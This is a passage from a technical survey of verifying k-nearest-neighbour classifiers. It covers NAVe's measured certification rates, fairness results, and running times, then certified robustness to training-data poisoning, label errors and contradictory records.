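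The published kNN verifiers do little about these three problems. NAVe's guarantees assume that the classifier uses real-number arithmetic, computes the distance to every training point and has no encoder. GeoAdEx makes the same assumptions and also excludes certain coincidences in the positions of the training points. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest avoiding these coincidences by adding a little random noise to the training points, which produces a slightly different classifier. Ranzato and colleagues present their 2025 method as exact for kNN classifiers, but they mention none of the three problems in their abstract.

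## Measured certification rates and running times

NAVe's developers tested it on nine public datasets in 2024. The results show how much a sound but incomplete verifier can prove in practice, and on which data it performs poorly.

### The NAVe experiments

The developers measured stability on seven of the datasets and individual fairness on the other two, COMPAS and German (a set of loan applicants). They dropped rows and columns with missing values, one-hot encoded the categories and scaled the numerical features to between 0 and 1. They kept about 20% to 30% of each dataset for testing, unless it came with its own test set.

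The experiments tested NAVe with k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, with Manhattan and Euclidean distance, and with intervals and zonotopes. The perturbation region was a box. In the stability tests, its radius ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 (up to 0.05 for the Letter dataset), so the maximum change to each feature was between 0.1% and 10% of its range. All experiments ran on a cloud machine with one 2.5 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory.

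The table shows how far the radius could grow while zonotopes still proved more than 80% of the test inputs stable, for all four values of k and both distances:

| Dataset | Contents | Radius up to which more than 80% are proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | Credit card applications | 0.1 |
| BreastCancer | Breast tumours | 0.05 |
| Fourclass | Artificial points with two features | 0.03 |
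| Pendigits | Digits written with an electronic pen | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | Patients' medical measurements | 0.005 |
| Letter | Printed capital letters | 0.005 |
| Satimage | Satellite images of land | 0.005 |

For Australian, 0.1 was the largest radius tested, so the true limit may be higher. The last three datasets fall below 80% at radii that are tiny in practice. In Diabetes, ages run from 21 to 81, so a radius of 0.005 is less than four months. For blood glucose, it is about 1 mg/dl, well within the ordinary error of a blood test.

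Certification rates on three of the seven datasets drop below 80% at changes well under 3%, so the developers' conclusion that kNN is generally robust to changes below 3% is too generous as a summary of all seven.

Zonotopes usually certified more of the test set than intervals, and often much more. The one exception was the German dataset with k = 1 and a radius of 0.02, where intervals certified 85% and zonotopes 84.5%, a difference of one person in a test set of 200. A verifier that ran both domains would certify at least 85% in that case.

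With 200 test inputs, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Small differences between values of k may therefore be due to chance, even though each proof is certain.

### High stability with many wrong labels

The developers reported robustness results for intervals with Euclidean distance. They stopped at a perturbation radius of 0.05 because the rates at larger radii were too low.

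The Diabetes dataset best shows why stability and robustness need separate figures. For radii up to 0.005, NAVe proved about 80% of the test inputs stable but only about 60% robust. The classifier labels only about 70% of the test inputs correctly, so no verifier can prove more than that share robust.

These figures are roughly what we'd expect if stability and correctness were unrelated, since 80% of 70% is 56%. A doctor would therefore learn very little from a proof of stability about whether a diagnosis was correct. The numbers are too approximate to rule out a weak connection.

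On the Australian dataset, NAVe proved every test input stable for every k at a radius of 0.001. Robustness therefore equalled accuracy and could be raised only by making the classifier more accurate. In the GeoAdEx experiments, kNN labelled 80.5% to 84.5% of Australian test inputs correctly, depending on k, so robustness was probably in that range.

The main claim about NAVe is that it proves more than 90% "robustness" on several datasets for changes of up to 2%. If robustness requires the correct label, Diabetes can't be one of those datasets at any radius, and Australian probably can't either.

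### Fairness by race and gender

The fairness tests used the Noise-Cat rule to decide who counts as similar. The sensitive category was race for COMPAS and gender for German, and the numerical allowance ranged from 0 to 0.05.

With no numerical allowance, the classifier was fair to 64.7% of people in the COMPAS test set and 83.8% in the German one, averaged over the four values of k. Unlike the other rates, these are exact, because NAVe only has to run the ordinary classifier on each version of a person. For the remaining 35.3% of people in COMPAS, changing only their recorded race can change the prediction of whether they will reoffend.

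The two averages don't show that the German classifier is fairer in general, because the COMPAS test checks more alternatives for each person. A person counts as fairly treated only if the label is the same for every category, and COMPAS has several race categories while the German data has two genders.

The encoding probably also contributes to the low COMPAS figure. Changing a person's race reduces their Manhattan distance to everyone of the new race in the training set by 2 and increases their distance to everyone of the old race by 2. The change may therefore replace most of the neighbours with people of the new race. If the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, the majority label among the neighbours can easily change.

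Giving the race columns less weight would weaken this effect. Deleting them would make the altered versions of a person identical and so bring the figure to 100%, though features correlated with race would remain.

No value of k was consistently best. COMPAS was always fairest with k = 7, while German was mostly fairest with k = 1.

### Running times

Each of NAVe's published times is the average for one input at one radius, over the test set and the eight radii tested. Each time covers all four values of k.

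The slowest case was COMPAS with zonotopes and Euclidean distance, at about four minutes per person. The developers think the likely cause is one-hot encoding, which expanded the data from 10 features to 370. Every distance calculation and zonotope comparison has to process all 370 features.

Four minutes is fine for checking a single decision but slow for a large evaluation. At that speed, testing 1,000 people at eight radii would take about 22 days on the same machine. Each input can be checked separately, so 22 such machines could finish in about a day. The machine was also close to the least powerful available in the cloud, and NAVe is written in Python, so a faster implementation could probably reduce the time a lot.

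### Why a rate can be low

Suppose that NAVe proves a share $p$ of the test inputs stable and that an exact verifier would prove a share $e$. The share that NAVe leaves undecided is

$$1-p=(e-p)+(1-e).$$

Inputs that NAVe fails to certify are either stable inputs that it misses because its bounds are loose, or unstable inputs. Both groups tend to grow with the radius, so a falling certification rate doesn't show which one is responsible.

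On Diabetes, real instability is a plausible explanation. When a classifier is right only 70% of the time, many inputs often lie close to data points with a different label. Attack results also support this explanation. Of the four datasets shared by the NAVe and GeoAdEx experiments, Diabetes needed the smallest changes on average for k = 3.

Letter is different because kNN classifies it well, labelling 92.5% to 94% of the test inputs correctly in the GeoAdEx experiments. The NAVe paper attributes Letter's low certification rate to the size of the training set, since more training points and more features make abstract distances more likely to overlap. Letter has 15,000 training points in the version used for GeoAdEx, with 16 features and 26 labels. Pendigits also has 16 features, but only about half as many training points and 10 labels, and its certification rate stays above 80% up to a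 radius six times as large.

A dense training set makes a classifier unstable when the points near an input have different labels and are at nearly the same distance from it. If all the nearby points have the same label, adding more of them makes that label more stable.

Letter also shows how much of the difficulty can come from the bounds. Its features are whole numbers from 0 to 15, so after scaling, neighbouring values are 1/15 apart and the Manhattan distance between any two letters is a multiple of 1/15. Suppose two training points each differ from the input in all 16 features, lying on opposite sides of it in four features and on the same side in the other twelve.

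With intervals, the verifier can tell which point is closer only if their distances from the original input differ by more than $32\tau$. With an exact comparison, the twelve same-side features cancel, so a difference of more than $8\tau$ is enough. In steps of 1/15, the smallest differences that suffice are:

| Radius | Intervals | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 0.03 | 15 steps | 4 steps |
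| 0.05 | 25 steps | 7 steps |

Zonotopes do as well as the exact comparison here because no training value lies inside the region. They can still lose precision when both training points share the input's value in some feature, which is common among close neighbours in data like this.

At a radius of 0.05, the attacker can make the two points tie or swap places if their distances differ by six steps or fewer. The label might still be stable because other training points also vote.

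Another reason for caution about the Letter results is that the largest radius tested, 0.05, is smaller than the 1/15 gap between neighbouring feature values. Every altered input within that radius therefore has at least one feature value that the original measurements could not produce. If an attacker can change only the printed letter, and the program then measures it and rounds the features as before, none of those inputs can reach the classifier. The low rate matters only if the attacker can alter the feature values directly.

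### What the exact verifier adds

The exact verifier of Ranzato and colleagues can separate the undecided inputs that are robust from those that are not. In their tests on widely used datasets, it remained scalable and certified significantly more inputs than earlier methods, which left "many genuinely robust inputs uncertified".

This confirms that loose bounds are a substantial reason for low rates. If NAVe's rate falls from 90% to 60% as the radius grows, some of the newly unproved inputs may still be stable. But any input that the exact verifier leaves unproved is unstable, so tighter bounds could not certify it.

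NAVe's results limit how much an exact verifier can improve on them. On Australian at a radius of 0.001, NAVe already proves every input stable using intervals, so an exact verifier cannot prove more. It also cannot improve the fairness rates with no numerical allowance, which were already exact. Where NAVe proves more than 80% of inputs, the gain is less than 20 percentage points. Large gains are possible at larger radii and on datasets such as Diabetes, Letter and Satimage.

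An earlier Python version of the exact method verified more than 90% of inputs in tests on seven robustness datasets and four fairness datasets. NAVe's reported rates also exceed 90% on several datasets. Overall figures like these are of little use for comparing the two methods, because the rate depends so strongly on the dataset and the radius.

A proper comparison of NAVe with the exact verifier uses the same training data, test inputs, scaling, k, distance, radius and tie-breaking rule for both. The exact verifier then certifies every input that NAVe certifies, so even one additional certified input is a real gain in precision. If the verifiers use different random test sets of 200 inputs each, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

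## Proofs when the training data may have been altered

Every proof so far has taken the training data as given. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data and may change a prediction without touching the input. kNN is an easy target because it keeps its training data and uses them for every prediction. If k = 1, an attacker who knows the input can add a single training point at the same location with a different label to change the prediction. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* points out that developers often collect training data from online repositories or through crowdsourcing, where outsiders can contribute.

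Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld prove in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that computing an optimal insertion attack is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker can insert only one point. This gives a defender little protection, since an attack can do harm without being optimal.

An attacker may move training points slightly, insert or remove points, or change labels. Each threat needs its own kind of proof because small moves change many distances a little, insertions and removals change which points are the neighbours, and a new label changes a vote but no distance.

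### Moving the points is not the same as moving the input

NAVe's developers claim that their tool also covers training points that move by up to $\tau$ in each feature. They argue that the abstract distances are the same whether the input or the training point moves. For intervals, this is easy to check. If the input has the value $x$ in some feature and the training point has the value $s$, then

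$$\big|[x-\tau,\;x+\tau]-s\big|=\big|x-[s-\tau,\;s+\tau]\big|,$$

because both sides are the absolute value of $[x-s-\tau,\;x-s+\tau]$. The developers show the same for zonotopes and conclude that a proof of stability for the input is also a proof against this kind of poisoning.

The equation holds for each distance separately, but a vote depends on how the distances compare. Suppose the input is 0, k = 1, $\tau=1$, and the training points are A-labelled at 2 and B-labelled at 3. As shown earlier, no allowed move of the input changes the label. But if the training points move independently, the A point can move to 3 and the B point to 2, which changes the label to B.

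The zonotope proof for these two points relied on a noise symbol that both distances shared. If the points move independently, they need separate symbols. Their distances from the input are then $2+\epsilon_1$ and $3+\epsilon_2$, and the difference is

$$-1+\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2,$$

which can be as large as 1. A verifier that keeps the shared symbol proves only that the label survives when all training points shift by the same amount in the same direction. That is just another way of moving the input.

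Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how poisoning is defined. NAVe's developers define it as a function that turns one dataset into another, and they derive it from a separate box around each training point. This most naturally means that each point moves independently. If so, their conclusion holds for intervals but not for zonotopes.

The interval dominance test is safe here because it does not rely on two distances changing together. In the example, the overlap between the two distance intervals caused a false alarm when the input moved, but the alarm is correct when the training points move. For two labels and odd k, the interval test $U_A<L_B$ is exact, because the training points vary independently, which is the case Karlaš and colleagues studied.

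A classifier can tolerate much larger changes to the input than to the training points. In the example, the input can safely move by less than 2.5, but each training point can safely move only by less than 0.5. The 0.5 limit is the hypothesis margin of Saralajew and colleagues, which is exact when the training points move, though it was only a loose bound when the input moved.

So NAVe's interval results carry over to training data that has been moved, but its zonotope results don't. For example, the Diabetes predictions that intervals proved stable at a radius of 0.005 would also stay the same if an attacker moved every training point by up to 0.5% of each feature's range, provided that the scaling and k didn't change. The exact comparisons, precedence graphs and linear programs from earlier sections don't carry over either, because their extra precision depends on all distances sharing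 one input.

### A guarantee from the vote margin

If the attacker can alter a training point in any way at all, bounds on its distance are useless, but the point still has only one vote. Jia, Liu and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turn this into a very simple guarantee. Suppose that the winning label gets $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $s_b$. In the worst case, each altered point turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. The label therefore survives any $e$ alterations if

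$$s_a-s_b>2e.$$

An attacker may insert, remove or modify training points. The classifier needs a fixed rule for breaking distance ties, because random tie-breaking could change the neighbours even without an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking the training points by a cryptographic hash.

A small k limits how many altered training points a proof can cover, even when the vote is unanimous. With k = 7, the guarantee covers at most three altered points, and covering 1,000 requires a k of at least 2,001. Such a large k includes distant neighbours in the vote, which can make the classifier less accurate.

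The guarantee still compares well with two defences that train many classifiers on parts of the data and combine their votes. In those defences, one altered example can corrupt several of the classifiers. Jia and colleagues tested a variant of kNN, in which every training point within a fixed radius votes, on MNIST with 1,000 altered training images. Its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than one defence's and 40.8% higher than the other's.

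Part of this advantage comes from considering several inputs together. An attacker who can alter three points may be able to change either of two predictions but not both. If the two predictions have different labels, removing a point can take a vote away from only one of them. This reasoning works for the fixed-radius variant but not for kNN, because removing one neighbour there brings in another.

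### Inserted points and the choice of k

A proof based on the vote margin holds only if k is fixed, but developers often choose k by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, ten groups, classify each group using the other nine, and pick the k with the lowest average error. An inserted point far from the input can therefore still change the predicted label, for example by raising the chosen k from 3 to 5 so that two more neighbours vote.

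*Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) gave the first sound method that covers both steps. It starts from training data that may contain up to $n$ unidentified inserted points. (In the rest of this section, $n$ counts altered points, not features.) The prediction is robust if the label stays the same after removing any set of up to $n$ points and choosing k again. The bound $n$ is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data alone.

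Trying every set is feasible only for tiny datasets. With 135 training points and $n=3$ there are 410,175 sets, and with 60,000 points and $n=180$ there are more than $10^{530}$. The 2022 method uses bounds instead.

The method first finds every k that cross-validation might choose. For each candidate k and each held-out training point, it checks whether removing up to $n$ neighbours could make a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. These checks give lower and upper bounds on each candidate's error. Suppose the error is 4–8% for k = 1, 3–6% for k = 3, and 7–12% for k = 5. Then cross-validation can never choose k = 5, because k = 3 always has a lower error, but k = 1 and k = 3 both remain possible.

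The method then checks the vote for each remaining k. After up to $n$ removals, the k nearest neighbours are always among the original $k+n$ nearest, so more distant points don't matter. The worst case is removing $n$ points with the winning label. If that label still wins among the k points left, no other removal can change the result.

For example, let k = 3 and $n=2$, and let the five nearest points have the labels A, A, B, A and A, in order of distance. Removing two A points leaves two A points and one B point, so A still wins. The vote margin can't certify even one alteration, because the original vote is only 2–1 and relabelling the nearest point would make B win. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers only points that the attacker has inserted, while Jia and colleagues' guarantee also covers modified and missing points.

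### Certified, falsified or unknown

The 2022 method can't show that a prediction is not robust. The 2023 method in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* adds a search for a set of removals that changes the label:

1. A quick check applies the vote test to every candidate k, without any cross-validation. If the same label wins every time, the prediction is certified.
2. Otherwise, the tool works out for each candidate k how many nearby points an attacker would have to have inserted to change the vote. Removing more points never makes a change of label harder, so a binary search finds this number quickly. For $n=180$ it takes 8 checks instead of up to 180.
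3. The tool then tries only sets that remove at least that many nearby points. It may also remove distant points, since they can affect the choice of k. For each set it chooses k again and reclassifies the input.

If the label changes, the tool returns "falsified", with the removed points as evidence. If no sets remain to try, it certifies the prediction. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

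Repeating the whole cross-validation for every set of removals would be slow, so the tool runs it once and then updates the result for each set. It reclassifies a held-out point only if the removals include one of its neighbours and the quick check can't rule out a change.

On small datasets, enumeration gives the true answers. Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, has 135 training points and 15 test inputs. With $n=2$, enumeration certified 14 inputs and falsified one, taking 3,086 seconds per input. The new tool gave the same answers in 5 seconds. The 2022 method certified 13 according to the results table but 11 according to the text, and the vote margin certified none. On Digits, with 1,617 training images and $n=1$, enumeration settled only one of 180 inputs within the limit of two hours per input. The new tool settled all 180 in an average of 3 seconds.

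The larger tests used up to 60,000 training points and allowed 1,800 seconds per input. HAR contains smartphone readings of human activity. The last two columns show the share of inputs that the older methods left undecided:

| Dataset | $n$ | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Seconds per input | Unknown, vote margin | Unknown, 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 | 100% | 26.7% |
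| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 | 100% | 19.4% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 100% | 28.3% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 | 100% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 | 90.0% | 64.0% |

The new tool certifies almost exactly as many inputs as the 2022 method on every dataset except Iris, which has only 15 test inputs. On CIFAR-10, both certify 36%. The new tool's refutations are the advance. They show that nearly all the cases the older method left undecided were predictions that really could change, so the older method's bounds were already tight.

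The comparison with the vote margin is less fair because the vote-margin guarantee covers more kinds of alteration. That guarantee also can't cover 97 altered points unless k is at least 195, which probably explains why it fails on HAR.

Letter does so badly because it has 26 labels and only about 730 training points for each. An attacker who inserted 190 points could supply a quarter of the examples of one letter. "Falsified" means that the prediction could have been different if some of the points were malicious, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

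### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong without an attacker, for instance because past decisions were biased against a group. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* covers up to $n$ wrong labels. Changing labels doesn't affect distances, so the neighbours stay the same for a fixed k and input. Each wrong label can reduce the gap between two labels by two votes, which leads to the same condition as the vote margin of Jia and colleagues. For a fixed k, an attacker who can alter points in any way therefore has no advantage over one who can only relabel them.

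The method also covers the choice of k, using error bounds as before, and small changes to the input. It uses distance intervals to find every training point that might be among the k nearest, then counts the votes of all those with rival labels. Suppose k = 15 and only three possible neighbours have a label other than A. The worst vote is then 12–3. If at most four labels are wrong, the vote can fall only to 8–7, so A is certain to win.

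Li, Wang and Wang tested this on six datasets, with features other than the protected one allowed to vary by 1% of their range in the strictest test:

| Dataset and protected feature | $n$ | Wrong labels only | Also any protected category | Also small changes to other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, gender | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 10 | 95.0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Adult, race | 50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 53.5% |

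No test took more than about five seconds per person. On COMPAS, ten wrong labels among 10,500 put few predictions in doubt, while changing the recorded race put many more in doubt. The share of predictions the method certifies is a lower bound on the share that are safe. On Student, a small dataset of school results, it certified 60.0% of predictions as safe from one wrong label, while enumeration showed that 70.8% were safe.

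Finding the most damaging labels to change is a harder problem for an attacker. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that comes provably close to the best choice. Its running time is linear in the number of training points but doubly exponential in the number of features, so it is practical only for data with very few features.

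### Records that contradict each other

Contradictions in a dataset can reveal errors. If a patient number should determine a blood type but two rows give the same patient different types, at least one row is wrong. A repair deletes rows until no contradiction remains, without deleting more than necessary. Fan and Koutris (2022), in *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, call a prediction certifiably robust if every repair leads to the same label.

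In one of their examples, k = 3 and the six training rows include two contradictory pairs. A repair keeps one row from each pair, so there are four repairs. The three nearest neighbours differ from repair to repair, but two of them always have the label 0, so the prediction is certain.

When the data contains many contradictions, there are too many repairs to list, and whether a faster method exists depends on the rules the data must obey. Fan and Koutris prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the conditions of the rules are nested, or if an equivalent set of rules has this property. "City determines region" and "city and street determine postcode" are nested, because the second condition contains the first. The algorithm builds one repair to get a label, then checks for each rival label whether some other repair gives it at least as many votes. Its running time is also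 polynomial in k.

For all other sets of rules, the problem is coNP-complete, even for k = 1. Two rules can be enough, for example that patient number determines blood type and that passport number does too. Letting some rows have uncertain labels doesn't change which sets of rules are easy and which are hard.
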